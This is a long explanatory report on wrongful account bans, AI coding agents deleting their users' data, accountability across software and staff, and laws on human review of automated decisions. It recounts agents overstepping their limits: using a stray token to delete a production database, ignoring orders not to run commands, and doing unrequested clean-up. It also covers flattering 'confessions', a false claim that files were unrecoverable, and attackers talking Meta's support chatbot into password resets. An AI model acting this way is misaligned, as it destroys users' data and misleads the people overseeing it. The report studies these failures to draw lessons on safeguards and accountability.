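Companies sometimes restore a banned account after the press gets involved, even when the user's appeal failed or no appeal was allowed. The writer Rebecca Solnit lost her Facebook account in June 2025 and was told that she could not appeal. According to SFist (2025), Meta restored it within 30 minutes of a newspaper article about her, and a spokesman called the ban an error. After posting a video of herself with her daughter, Madison Archer, an Australian beautician, lost an Instagram business account that she had built over nine years. She appealed within minutes and Meta refused, but it restored the account and apologised after the Australian broadcaster ABC News contacted the company.

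Rodney got her accounts back only after the New York Times intervened. Google similarly reversed its decision quickly after the developer Noah's post went viral. Contacts also matter to people who need a platform to act against someone else, as the journalist did in the Oversight Board's case. The Board noted that a user without her connections would have had no recourse.

Such reversals are good evidence that an appeal process can miss errors that the company can recognise. Within 30 minutes of publication, Meta reversed a decision that Solnit supposedly could not challenge. A press inquiry reaches the communications department, whose staff can presumably pass the case to someone who can reopen an account, but an ordinary user has no comparable route.

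Publicity does not always get an account restored. When CTV News asked Meta about two Ontario users, Sivarajah and Gaskell, a spokesperson pointed to the account support available online. CP24 (2026) reports that both were still locked out after months of trying and had opened new accounts. When The Canadian Press asked about Ault, Meta pointed to a blog post about support, and it did not reply to CBC. A successful intervention also may not last. Meta restored one influencer's account, banned him again days later over copyright and then reinstated him.

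Prominent users may at least get an explanation. In autumn 2026, Meta restricted the accounts of Brazilian president Lula's campaign, the American protest coalition No Kings and a Senate candidate in Florida. Each time, it blamed errors in its systems (Wallace, 2026, *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings*).

Reported cases cannot show how often appeals fail, because they are a selected sample. People who get their accounts back through the appeal form have little reason to contact a newspaper, and editors are unlikely to print their stories. Journalists also tend to choose people who seem clearly innocent, whose bans Meta is more likely to reverse when it looks again. Abusers whose appeals rightly failed will rarely appear in these reports unless they misled the reporter.

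To measure how well the appeals process works, outsiders would need to know how many banned users appeal, how many win, and how many rejections an independent review of a random sample finds to be wrong. The Oversight Board's list of figures that platforms should publish includes account closures and their causes but not the results of appeals.

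## How do AI agents come to delete the data of the people they work for?

When an AI agent deletes its user's data, the user's chance of recovering it depends mostly on what the agent could reach and whether a copy existed elsewhere. Both factors mattered when the software company PocketOS lost its main database in April 2026.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for bookings, payments and customer records. It kept its data with Railway, a hosting company. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, PocketOS founder Jer Crane describes how an agent in the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted that data.

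The agent was doing a routine task in staging, a test version of the software that developers keep separate from production, the live version that customers use. Its login details did not match the ones the system expected. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, the unit of storage in which Railway keeps a database.

To do this, the agent needed an access token, and it found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web addresses, and says he did not know it could also delete data. The agent then sent Railway a single command with the token and the volume's identification number. Railway's API, the interface through which programs give it instructions, carried out the command without requiring confirmation.

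The volume held production data. According to Crane, the deletion took nine seconds and also wiped the backups, because Railway stored them in the same volume. His newest usable copy was three months old.

Railway's account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* by Mahmoud Abdelwahab, confirms the command and the token. Crane complained that every Railway token could do everything, but Abdelwahab says customers could limit a token to one workspace, project or environment, such as staging. He admits that Railway did not make this choice clear and that the easiest route produced a token with too much access. Limiting the token to staging should have blocked the deletion, but limiting it to the whole project might not have, because these limits control where a token works, not which commands it can run.

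The deletion happened on Friday 24 April, the date given in Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. This matches Crane's account, which places it on a Friday afternoon, the day after a Railway announcement of 23 April. ChatAI's *AI Coding Agent Deletes Startup's Entire Production Database in 9 Seconds* (2026) gives the date as "Friday, April 25", but 25 April was a Saturday.

On Saturday morning, people came to collect cars from rental firms that no longer had a record of them. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Some newer customers were missing from the restored database, but the payment service Stripe kept billing them.

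Crane wrote his post 30 hours into the incident, and several reports give that figure as the length of the outage. By then PocketOS was running on the old backup, with large gaps, and Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the rest. The recovery took two days, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) quotes Crane's message of 27 April saying that Railway had recovered the data.

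A copy had therefore survived. Abdelwahab says Railway keeps off-site disaster backups for all its customers, and that the agent's command only made PocketOS's backups look unavailable. But Railway has since started delaying the deletion of backups too, which suggests the command did more than change what customers could see. Either way, Crane could not reach a recent copy himself and had to wait for Railway's staff.

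### Railway's repair

Railway already had a soft delete when PocketOS lost its data, but it covered only deletions made on the dashboard, the website where customers manage their services. Railway kept a volume deleted there for 48 hours and emailed the customer a link to restore it. When a program deleted a volume through the API, Railway erased it immediately. After the PocketOS case, Railway extended the 48-hour period to the API.

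Railway's staff knew about this difference before Crane's loss. On 13 April, a customer reported in *Postgress volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026) that they had used the same API command to delete the wrong one of two volumes, and asked whether Railway had any copy. An employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent, and that the 48-hour period applied only to the dashboard. The reply did not mention disaster backups.

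Eleven days later, Crane lost his database to the same command. He wrote a post that drew 4.5 million views, and he got his data back. It is unclear whether Railway could also have recovered the earlier customer's volume. The contrast resembles cases in which banned users regained their accounts only after a journalist asked about them.

The longer wait slightly inconveniences people who want to delete something. In August, a customer complained that an unwanted volume was still there after every attempt to remove it. Railway replied automatically that the volume would disappear after 48 hours and that nobody could shorten the period (*Detached volume cannot be deleted*, 2026). Two days may also be too short for someone who has made a mistake. A firm that loses data on a Friday afternoon and notices on Monday morning will have missed the chance to recover it this way.

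### Deleting the wrong thing

In the summer of 2025, before PocketOS reported its loss, the owner of another software startup complained that Replit's coding agent had wiped out a key company database, according to Futurism's report on Crane.

Deleting things is a normal part of an agent's work. Programmers routinely create test data and temporary folders and then delete them, so an agent that could never delete would be of limited use to them. In many reported cases, the agent was cleaning up or making room for something and deleted the wrong target.

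OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models on 9 July 2026. According to Antipov (2026), in *Пользователи GPT-5.6 столкнулись с удалением личных файлов и баз данных*, the investor Matt Shumer said soon afterwards that one of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, had deleted almost every file on his Mac, and a few days later the developer Bruno Lemos said he had lost his production database.

Thibault Sottiaux, who leads the team behind OpenAI's coding agent Codex, looked into a handful of such reports. According to his explanation, which Willison (2026) reproduces, the model had usually tried to make `$HOME` point to a temporary folder, and then deleted the user's home folder by mistake. `$HOME` is a label that programs replace with the location of the home folder, which normally holds the user's documents, pictures and settings. The mistake could happen, for example, if the change did not take effect before the agent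 ran a command to delete whatever `$HOME` referred to.

This explanation fits the loss of Shumer's files better than the loss of Lemos's database. According to 鹭羽 (2026), in *危！GPT-5.6会自动删文件，AI初创老板痛失整台Mac*, Lemos had asked for a small set of test data to try out his app on his own computer. The agent produced the data and ran its tests without trouble, but then started clean-up operations he had not asked for. If the agent confused test data with live data, as happened at PocketOS, that would explain the loss of the database without any mistake about the home folder.

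Anthropic's models have deleted home folders too. In December 2025, the company's coding agent, Claude Code, erased most of a user's Mac with a command that listed three project folders and then `~/`, another shorthand for the home folder. Willison (2025) reproduces the command. In a later case, Claude Opus 5 mistook a developer's home folder for a temporary backup and wiped it while trying to undo an earlier error, according to AInauten's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup*. Models from two companies have made similar mistakes, so a flaw in a single model probably doesn't explain them all.

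An agent can also target the right folder and still delete files elsewhere. In September 2026, a developer wrote that he had told Claude Code to change only a copy of his project. The copy apparently contained a directory junction, a Windows feature that looks like an ordinary folder but leads to another place on the disk. A program that deletes files through the junction will delete the originals.

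TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reports that the agent removed 48,218 files in 103 seconds. The developer had little chance to stop it at that speed. *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* (Cross, 2026) reports that the agent also deleted the local Git history, the record of earlier versions that programmers normally use to undo mistakes. The developer's account comes from a Reddit post that has since disappeared, and nobody has independently verified it.

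Nobody has publicly established the cause of the loss that gives Cross's article its title. In early November 2026, William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to renumber the pages of some old lecture notes and went to lunch. When he came back, his current syllabus and a year of notes on constitutional law were gone. Neither the version of Claude nor the software that gave it access to his files has been publicly identified. The agent may have misread the request, or the file-handling software may have malfunctioned.

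### Powers that go beyond the task

A mistake about the target destroys data only if the agent can delete that data. Codex can run in a sandbox, which isolates it from the rest of the computer. Its auto-review function checks risky commands and can block them. Most of the GPT-5.6 deletions occurred in full-access mode, with both the sandbox and auto-review switched off.

OpenAI said that such deletions were extremely rare but should not happen even with full access, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access*. It promised extra safeguards and said it would steer users towards safer settings. Full access lets users leave an agent to work alone, because it doesn't keep stopping to ask for permission. The setting is riskiest on a computer that holds family photos or the keys to a live database.

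An agent may be able to delete more than its user meant to allow. The investor Nick Davidov asked Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office tasks, to organise his wife's computer, according to Landymore in *Blundering Husband Asks Claude AI to “Organize” Wife’s PC*. He gave it permission to remove temporary Office files, but it could also remove other files, and it deleted a folder with 15 years of family photos. Similarly, the token at PocketOS was meant for web addresses but could also erase a database.

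### Warnings and confirmation

The agent deleted the data even though PocketOS had written safety rules for it and Cursor's standard instructions prohibited destructive commands unless the user asked for them. Crane cites an earlier case in which a Cursor user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING", and the agent acknowledged the order and then ran more commands. A Cursor employee attributed this to a critical bug in the mode that was supposed to restrict the agent.

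A rule in an agent's instructions is part of the text the model uses to choose its next action. The rule makes a forbidden command less likely, but the computer will still run the command if the model issues it. If the limit is set on an access token or a folder instead, the service or operating system blocks the command even if the model issues it.

A confirmation step can also catch a mistake, provided that a person has to answer it. Railway's dashboard asked customers to confirm before it deleted a project, but its API did not. Abdelwahab says this is because companies use the API for automatic scripts that update their software, and these scripts depend on Railway carrying out requests immediately. A confirmation step could halt them, and an agent might complete it by itself. Crane therefore wants a confirmation that an agent cannot complete, such as one sent by text message. Railway's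 soft delete lets the script continue while the data stays recoverable.

### Where a copy survived

The prospects of recovery depended less on how the deletion happened than on where the other copies were.

| Loss | Apparent cause | What brought the data back |
|---|---|---|
| PocketOS's database | Deletion meant for staging, with a very broad token | A copy that Railway's staff could reach |
| Shumer's Mac files | Probably confusion over the home folder | Nothing |
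| Lemos's database | Clean-up after a test | His own backup, an hour old |
| 48,218 project files | A link that led to the originals | No known recovery |
| Davidov's family photos | Permission for one kind of file, power over all | iCloud's 30-day retention |
| Baude's law notes | Unknown | Dropbox's version history |

Baude's files were in a folder on Dropbox, a storage service that keeps earlier versions of files on its own computers, where Claude could not access them. Lemos had made a backup by hand an hour before the deletion. If he had waited until the evening, he would have been much worse off, because the agent could not restore an automatic backup.

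Davidov's case shows why synchronising files between devices is a poor substitute for a backup. The agent deleted the photos with typed commands, which bypass the Mac's Trash, and Apple's iCloud service then copied the deletion. Davidov had no separate backup. Tens of thousands of files survived because iCloud keeps deleted files for 30 days, as Apple's support staff told him, according to Particle.news' *VC Says Anthropic’s Claude Agent Deleted 15 Years of Family Photos*.

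Backups don't help either if the command that destroys the data also destroys them. This happened to PocketOS and to the developer Alexey Grigorev. Grigorev used Claude Code while moving a website to new hosting and lost 2.5 years of records, along with the snapshots (saved copies) he would have used to restore them, according to Tom's Hardware's *Claude Code deletes developers' production setup, including its database and snapshots*.

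### The same losses without AI

Many of these failures can happen without an AI model. In 2024, Google Cloud accidentally deleted the private cloud of UniSuper, an Australian pension fund. In a forum thread started by aarondf, a commenter who had written about the case at the time said the deletion happened because UniSuper's system had been set to expire after one year. Google Cloud treated the system as a single item, so all of it could be deleted at once.

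In that case, ordinary software followed a wrong setting, and it had the power to remove a customer's entire system in one step. A waiting period before the final deletion might have helped. A more capable model would not have, because no agent had misunderstood a task.

People are now quick to suspect AI when data disappears. In October 2026, the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet reported that an AI agent had erased the finished second season of the reality series *The Challenge Sverige*, which was due to start on 22 November. The production company had supposedly given the agent access to its server. *Did AI Really Delete This Reality Show's Entire Season* (Prada, 2026) presented the story as another case like PocketOS, although its subheading gave the broadcaster's quite different explanation.

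The broadcaster TV4 investigated the loss of a Swedish reality series and found that a person had deleted it by mistake and that a backup had failed. *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026) reports that no AI was involved. The raw footage survived, so editors could cut the season again, but TV4 had to postpone the premiere to 2027. Aftonbladet put the loss at hundreds of days of work, according to Euronews' *Did an AI agent delete an entire season* (2026). TV4's finding is the best available evidence, so this case should not be counted as a deletion by an AI agent.

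### Why an agent's confession is weak evidence

After the deletion, Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the data and published its reply as a written confession. The agent listed the rules it had broken and wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and that "I violated every principle I was given". The Verge, in *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database"*, advised readers to treat the details with some skepticism because some came from the chatbot itself.

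A language model composes such an answer after the event, using text that includes its instructions, the record of its commands and the user's question. It can produce a convincing motive whether or not that motive led to the deletion. Crane's question also implied that the agent was at fault, and chatbots tend to agree with their users. Gizmodo's *Claude-Powered Agent Apparently Deletes Company Database, Debases Itself Further in Confession* points out that agents run on the same obsequious models as consumer chatbots.

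Some of the confession can be checked. Crane says the rules it quotes are consistent with Cursor's published instructions and his own, so the agent probably had them in its input. The command is also on record. But no one can confirm from a log that the agent made the guess about staging. The model may not have distinguished staging from production at all when it issued the command, and Crane's question might still have produced much the same apology. Developers would learn more by repeating the task many times on a harmless copy, changing one thing at a time, such as the warning or the token's permissions, and counting how often the agent deletes the volume.

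Agents can be more useful when they explain what happened than when they explain why. After the December 2025 deletion, Claude read the log and pointed to the stray `~/` at the end of the command. Anyone who knows that `~/` means the home directory can confirm this from the same line.

Even an agent's factual statements can be wrong. Claude told Baude that his files could not be restored, according to PC Format's *„Masz prawo być zły”* (2026), but Dropbox then restored them. A user who believed such a message might stop looking for a copy and let a recovery period run out.

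### What OpenAI found before release

OpenAI had seen signs of this behaviour before it released GPT-5.6. Its system card, the developer's report on its tests of a new model, describes a case from the company's own use. Someone asked GPT-5.6 Sol to delete three virtual machines, which are simulated computers on a remote server, numbered 1, 2 and 3. When the model could not find them where it had been told to look, it chose machines 5, 6 and 7 instead, stopped the programs running on them and forcibly deleted working folders. It stopped only when the user objected, and then acknowledged that unsaved work on one machine might be lost.

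According to 鹭羽, OpenAI says the model read its instructions too loosely and treated any action as permitted unless someone had expressly forbidden it. That would also explain Lemos's loss, since he had asked for test data and presumably had not thought to forbid deleting his database. Warnings are therefore a weak safeguard, because a user would have to foresee every harmful shortcut.

The system card also reports that, in simulated tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol took "severity level 3" actions slightly more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.5. Antipov explains that this category includes deleting data without permission, switching off monitoring, getting around safeguards and sending confidential information to unapproved services. The increase therefore does not show that deletions became more common, and the comparison does not measure how often either model deletes the wrong thing.

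To judge how likely an agent is to delete their data, users would need to know how often this happens per task. As with wrongful bans, even a very low rate could mean many losses if enough people use the agent.

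## Who is accountable when a decision passes between software and staff?

Being accountable for a decision means having to explain it to someone who can question it and demand a correction. When someone loses an account or data, their case usually passes through several programs, departments or companies, and any of these handoffs can leave nobody accountable, even when all the staff follow their instructions.

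### How a case loses its owner

Suppose fraud-detection software flags a shop's account because of three unusual payments. It sends the label "fraud" to the program that closes accounts, but not the payment details. When the shopkeeper writes to support, the agent sees only the label and the closure date. The agent can't compare the shopkeeper's receipts with the payments or reopen the account, so the reply repeats the label. A fraud specialist could reopen the account in a minute, but the support team's rules don't let it forward closed fraud cases.

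The software's designers did not see the case, the agent could not change the decision, and the specialist did not receive the case. Each can truthfully say they never refused the shopkeeper anything they had the power to give. The accusation also seems more certain once it reaches staff, because the agent reads "fraud" as a finding when the software had only made an estimate.

Handoffs from staff to software can fail too. At Discord, reviewers who had the evidence cleared users the software had flagged, but a bug kept the bans in place.

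### Three explanations for missing responsibility

In *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996), the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described several barriers to holding anyone accountable for harm done by computers. One is "many hands", a phrase the political theorist Dennis Thompson had applied to governments. Large groups build and run computer systems, so the people closest to a harm are often not the ones whose decisions led to it. Nissenbaum's main example was the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s after failures in its programming, safety design and testing. She did not accept many hands as an excuse, and her proposed remedies included strict liability for defective consumer software, which would make producers pay even if nobody could prove carelessness.

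Her explanation fits wrongful bans well, since different teams may write the rule, train the classifier, choose its cut-off and answer complaints. It works less well for why a ban stays in place after the user complains, because one person with the right access can often correct the mistake, even if many people contributed to it.

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias started from the usual view that people are responsible for a machine only if they can know how it will behave and can control it. This condition may not hold for a machine that learns from experience, because neither its maker nor its operator can predict what it will do. Matthias concluded that society must either stop using such machines or accept that, for some of the harm they do, nobody can justly be blamed.

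The deletion at PocketOS comes close to what Matthias had in mind, because nobody could have predicted that the agent would delete that volume. But people had decided what the agent could reach and whether a deleted volume would stay recoverable, and they can answer for those choices even if they didn't foresee the mistake. His argument fits Discord's bug even less well, since engineers could trace it to ordinary code. It also doesn't excuse a failed appeal, because the company can reconsider even an unpredictable decision once the user complains.

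In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that human operators can take the blame for automated systems they barely controlled. The operator protects the system's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. One of her cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice had blocked the aircraft's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and pilots used to relying on automation suddenly had to fly the plane with confusing information. Much of the blame then fell on the pilots.

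Amazon's cloud business, AWS, may offer a more recent example. The developer Abdelkader Boudih writes in *AWS Fired the One Employee Who Gave a Damn* (2026) that the company's coding agent, Kiro, deleted and rebuilt a live system in December 2025 using permissions inherited from an engineer, causing a 13-hour outage. He quotes Amazon as calling this "user error" and blaming misconfigured access controls. Elish's description fits if the engineer had no practical way to give the agent fewer permissions, but the blame is fair if the engineer ignored an obvious safer setting. Her idea is of little help when a chatbot handles the whole request and no employee is close enough to blame.

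### The AWS account that nobody could reopen

In the summer of 2025, AWS closed Boudih's ten-year-old account and told him that its contents were gone. He describes the dispute in *AWS deleted my 10-year account and all data without warning* (2025). Because he is a party to the dispute, he is not a neutral observer.

Someone else had been paying Boudih's bill of about $200 a month, and then stopped. On 10 July, AWS gave him five days to verify the account. When he contacted support on 14 July, the form had already expired, and a new one did not arrive until 20 July. He sent his identity document and a utility bill the next day. AWS replied that it could not read the document, and on 23 July it closed the account.

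Boudih then asked whether his data still existed. AWS replied, "Your case is being reviewed by our service team." He asked for temporary read-only access so that he could copy his files, and AWS refused. On 28 July he asked for a yes or no, and an agent assured him that AWS understood the urgency. The next day, AWS told him that it had terminated everything on the account because he had missed the verification deadline, and its last message, on 30 July, asked him to rate the correspondence.

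By then, nine support agents had answered Boudih, all from an address that does not accept replies, according to his second post, *AWS Restored My Account*. He published his complaint on 2 August. Two days later he heard from Tarus Balog, an AWS employee whose job was to work with open-source software companies. Balog wrote that people in leadership knew about the post and that he had been asked to find out what had happened. He had the case raised to a very high urgency, and more than 50 internal emails followed. Boudih got his account back on the morning of 6 August.

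Boudih's servers had only been stopped, so they could be started again, whereas a terminated server on AWS is supposed to be gone for good. AWS had terminated his database, but a backup survived from 19 July, four days after the date AWS gave for terminating everything. Boudih recovered most of his data and lost a few weeks of work.

Balog also told Boudih that the likely cause was that AWS had linked his resources to the other party's account when that party took over the bill. When the payments stopped, both accounts were affected, and AWS could not separate them without first restoring both. Boudih had kept his own payment card on file, but AWS had refused to switch the billing to it, citing privacy.

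The support agents had passed on the word "terminated" without the facts that would have shown it was wrong. They may have believed it, since Boudih says some of them admitted they could not make decisions. Other staff could restore the account. In *Amazon Web Services* (2026), Balog writes that he only managed to "poke the right bear" and that the support team did the rest. AWS therefore had people who could repair the loss all along, but Boudih's case did not reach them for more than three weeks.

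Boudih credits Balog, not bad publicity, with the return of his data. But Balog wrote to him because of the post, so a customer without an audience might have received nothing more after the request for a rating.

Most of these details come from Boudih. Balog independently confirms the main points, that AWS told a customer his data was deleted and that its staff then restored it. There is much weaker evidence for another explanation, which Boudih heard from an anonymous person who claimed to work at AWS. This person said a colleague had mistyped a command during a trial run on little-used accounts, causing a real deletion. Boudih says he cannot prove this.

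The closure also hurt people who had no part in the dispute with AWS. Water damage destroyed the server room of a call centre with 60 workers. Boudih had backups of its systems but could not use them because the encryption keys were on his blocked servers. AWS opened a formal review of the error, but in May 2026 Boudih wrote that he had seen no public result. AWS dismissed Balog that month, and neither man claims the rescue was the reason.

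### A chatbot with the power to reset passwords

Boudih's support agents lacked the authority to correct a mistake, while Meta's support chatbot was able to give an account to a stranger. Attackers told the chatbot that they had been hacked and asked it to send a code to their own email address. They could then use the code to reset the password and take over any Instagram account without two-factor authentication, a second check at login such as a code from the owner's phone.

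Whittaker (2026), in *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked*, quotes the notice Meta filed with the attorney general of Maine. The attacks lasted from around 17 April 2026 until the start of June, and Meta notified 20,225 people. Meta wrote that the tool had "functioned as intended", but that a bug in separate code had kept the system from checking whether the email address belonged to the account.

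The count of affected accounts later rose to 34,000, according to internal documents obtained by the New York Times and cited in Europa Press' *La brecha de seguridad en la IA de soporte de Meta* (2026). Attackers had gained access to personal data in about 20,000 of them, so 34,000 is not a count of complete takeovers. They also changed 3,500 usernames, which freed the old names for anyone to register. Meta cannot simply return a name that now belongs to another account, so an owner in that position can get the account back and still lose the name.

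Meta fairly distinguishes a missing check in ordinary code from a chatbot that can be talked into breaking its rules, since engineers need to know which fault to repair. But the distinction doesn't help an owner who has lost an account. Meta had connected the chatbot to a function that could transfer control of an account, and relied on other software to check that the request was genuine. A support worker who sends a reset link to an unfamiliar address can at least be asked why. Here nobody had to approve the change, so the same mistake could be repeated thousands of times.

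The people who lost their accounts said they had no way to take the matter to a human, according to 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access*. None of the coverage identifies a person or team at Meta responsible for deciding that the chatbot was safe to connect to password resets.

Meta paused that password experiment but kept its other AI products running. It defends them by saying that 30% more users in the United States and Canada recovered hacked accounts the year before, an increase it credits to its AI support. If the figure is right, that is a real benefit, but it would be a poor reason to have no one in charge of the resets. Android Authority's *Hackers used Meta AI to expose over 34,000 Instagram accounts* (2026) compares the chatbot to an employee who wrongly approves a request, except that the chatbot makes the error around the clock.

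### How far does Moffatt v. Air Canada reach?

A Canadian tribunal has held Air Canada responsible for what its chatbot told a customer. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on the airline's website about bereavement fares. It replied that customers could apply within 90 days of the ticket being issued, even after travelling. Another page of the website ruled out applications after the trip. Moffatt bought two flights and applied within the 90 days. Air Canada refused the application, although an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

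In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers (2024) called this "a remarkable submission" because it amounted to treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity. He held that the chatbot was part of the website, that Air Canada was responsible for everything on the site, and that customers did not have to check one part of it against another. Air Canada had to pay C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

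The legal ground was negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed a duty of care, that its information was wrong or misleading, that the company had been careless, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on the information and lost money as a result. Air Canada had not said how its chatbot worked, so the ruling does not depend on whether the chatbot used a modern AI model.

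The decision carries little formal weight. It comes from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims of up to C$5,000. In a later case, the tribunal described its previous decisions as persuasive but not binding. According to the Provincial Court of British Columbia's *Claims up to $5,000*, a judge can take a claim away from the tribunal if the issue is important enough for a court to set a precedent, but no judge did so here. Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, told fellow private-law scholars that it was a "low-level decision" with a rather superficial analysis, though he expected many similar cases.

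Air Canada also made the case easier to decide by invoking its contract terms without supplying them, which left Rivers with no contractual defence to assess. A company that properly submitted a clear disclaimer to a court might do better.

Moffatt's claim was about false information, which is a different kind of harm from a wrongful ban or deletion. The ruling would be most useful to someone who lost data because of what a support chatbot told them. If a chatbot wrongly said that an account's contents were gone, and the user stopped looking until the recovery period ran out, the claim would look much like Moffatt's. The ruling would be harder to use against the ban itself. Still, it is hard to dispute its reasoning that a company choosing to communicate with customers through software cannot expect them to work out which part of the company a message comes from.

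### Should whoever grants the power bear the loss?

The same reasoning can count against people who lose data to their own agents. A deployer is the person or company that puts an AI system to work and decides what it can access. Air Canada and Meta deployed their chatbots, and PocketOS deployed its coding agent. On one view, a deployer who grants broad powers should bear the loss. The deployer benefits from the work, knows which data matters, and can restrict the agent or keep a separate copy. If someone else always bore the loss, deployers would have less reason to be careful.

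In the PocketOS case, this view is right about the backups. The company could have kept a recent copy with another provider, and the makers of the agent and the model could not have done that for it. The view works less well for the token, because the host, Railway, had not made clear what the token allowed, and a deployer can hardly be said to have granted a power it was not clearly told about.

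The other companies each controlled a different factor in the loss. Cursor could have blocked destructive commands instead of only forbidding them. Anthropic could make its model less likely to issue such a command, but it did not choose the token or know what the volume held. Railway was probably best placed to prevent a permanent loss, because extending its soft delete to commands like this one would have protected every customer, whichever agent they used.

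It therefore makes more sense to ask what each party knew and could have prevented than to look for a single culprit. The deployer should answer for risks it could see and reduce. But the deployer's permission to run the system does not excuse a supplier that hid something the system could do or left out a safeguard that would have been easy to add.

### What a handoff record must contain

Dividing responsibility this way requires knowing what happened at each step. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) examined 63 public documents about AI agents, most of them research papers, to see which parts of this path they made clear. Records of what an agent did were clear in 37, a way to recover from a wrong action in only 2, and a way to challenge one in only 1. These counts suggest that developers describe logging much more readily than repair. They don't measure how often agents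 lack these safeguards, because the documents were chosen for their technical detail and companies may have safeguards they don't publish.

A log helps only if it reaches someone who can act on it. When a case moves from one system or team to the next, a five-part record should move with it. Boudih's case suggests what each part would have added.

| Part of the record | What it holds | In Boudih's case |
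|---|---|---|
| Action identifier | One reference for the closure or deletion, used by every team | A single case for all nine agents and the billing staff |
| Evidence | The material behind the decision and the present state of the data | The rejected document, the stopped servers and the backup of 19 July |
| Rule applied | The exact rule, its version and how the facts met it | The verification deadline and the link to the other payer |
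| Named owner | The person who must answer, and by when | Someone to reply to, instead of an address that takes no replies |
| Power to reverse | What the owner can restore, and who can do the rest | Read-only access at once, then a request to the team that could restart the servers |

The identifier matters most when several companies are involved. PocketOS, Cursor, Anthropic and Railway could each have a correct log of the same nine seconds and still struggle to match their logs. Shi and DiFranzo point out that someone with a right to complain may be unable to use it because they cannot identify the action involved. This is especially likely for outsiders, such as the customers of a car rental firm, who never dealt with the agent.

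Access to the full record should be limited because it may contain identity documents, another person's messages or details that would help a fraudster avoid detection. A moderator who handles child abuse cases also should not have to give their name to the people they ban. The company can show the user a reference number, the rule, the main facts and a deadline for the reply, while staff can see the full evidence and the name of the employee responsible for the case.

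Whoever owns a decision must also have the power to reverse it. If a company puts an employee's name on every closed account but doesn't let that employee reopen one, it has only created another moral crumple zone. The owner need not be able to restore a server personally, but must be able to stop further deletion and require an answer from the team that can restore it.

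## Which laws give a right to have a person review an automated decision?

Some laws require a company to involve a person who can change an automated decision. The best known is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. It has applied since 2018 and protects people in the EU even when the company is based elsewhere. Several other jurisdictions have similar rules, but they differ in which decisions they cover and whether the person must be involved before or after the harm occurs.

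### The elements of Article 22

Under the central wording, reproduced in the DPO Centre's *Article 22*, people have the right "not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Verfassungsblog (2023) divides this into three conditions: there is a decision about an individual, software alone makes it, and its effect is serious enough.

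Under the second condition, Article 22 does not apply if an employee takes part in the decision, so a company could try to avoid the article by having someone click "approve" on every ban the software proposes. The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), rejected this in draft guidance in 2025. It argued that the employee must have real authority to overrule the software and must use it when a case calls for it, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026).

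A decision has a legal effect if it changes someone's rights or legal position. Guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities endorsed in 2018 give the cancellation of a contract as an example. A "similarly significant" effect is harder to define. The GDPR's preamble gives the example of the automatic refusal of an online credit application. Under the guidelines, the relevant factors include how far the decision changes a person's circumstances and how long the change lasts.

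A company may still leave a serious decision to software if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Under the *General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR)*, as published on GDPR.eu, a company that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. If the company relies on a law, that law must contain suitable safeguards. The conditions are stricter for sensitive data, such as information about health or sexual orientation.

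*Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*, from Ireland's Data Protection Commission, states that these safeguards "may include" human intervention, but the regulation requires it as a minimum for decisions based on contracts or consent. The difference matters because Meta and Google have their European headquarters in Ireland, which makes the Commission their lead regulator.

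The right to contest a decision goes further than the right to human intervention, which a company could provide by having an employee look at the same file again. To contest a ban, the user must know what the company relied on and be able to respond to it. Sarra (2020), in *Put Dialectics into the Machine*, calls the right to contest the apex of the tools in Article 22 and argues that companies should build their systems so that people can challenge the results.

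Lawyers long disagreed about whether Article 22 bans such decisions or gives each person a right that they have to invoke. Thouvenin, Früh and Henseler (2022) warned in *Article 22 GDPR on Automated Individual Decision-Making* that the choice had far-reaching consequences for both sides. If it is only a right, a company may let software close accounts until somebody objects, whereas under a ban the company needs one of the three exceptions before software closes any account.

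### Two credit cases that widened the rule

The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU), settled that question in a case about credit scores. A lender had refused a loan to a person known as OQ after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied negative information. SCHUFA argued that it had only calculated a score and that the lender had made the decision.

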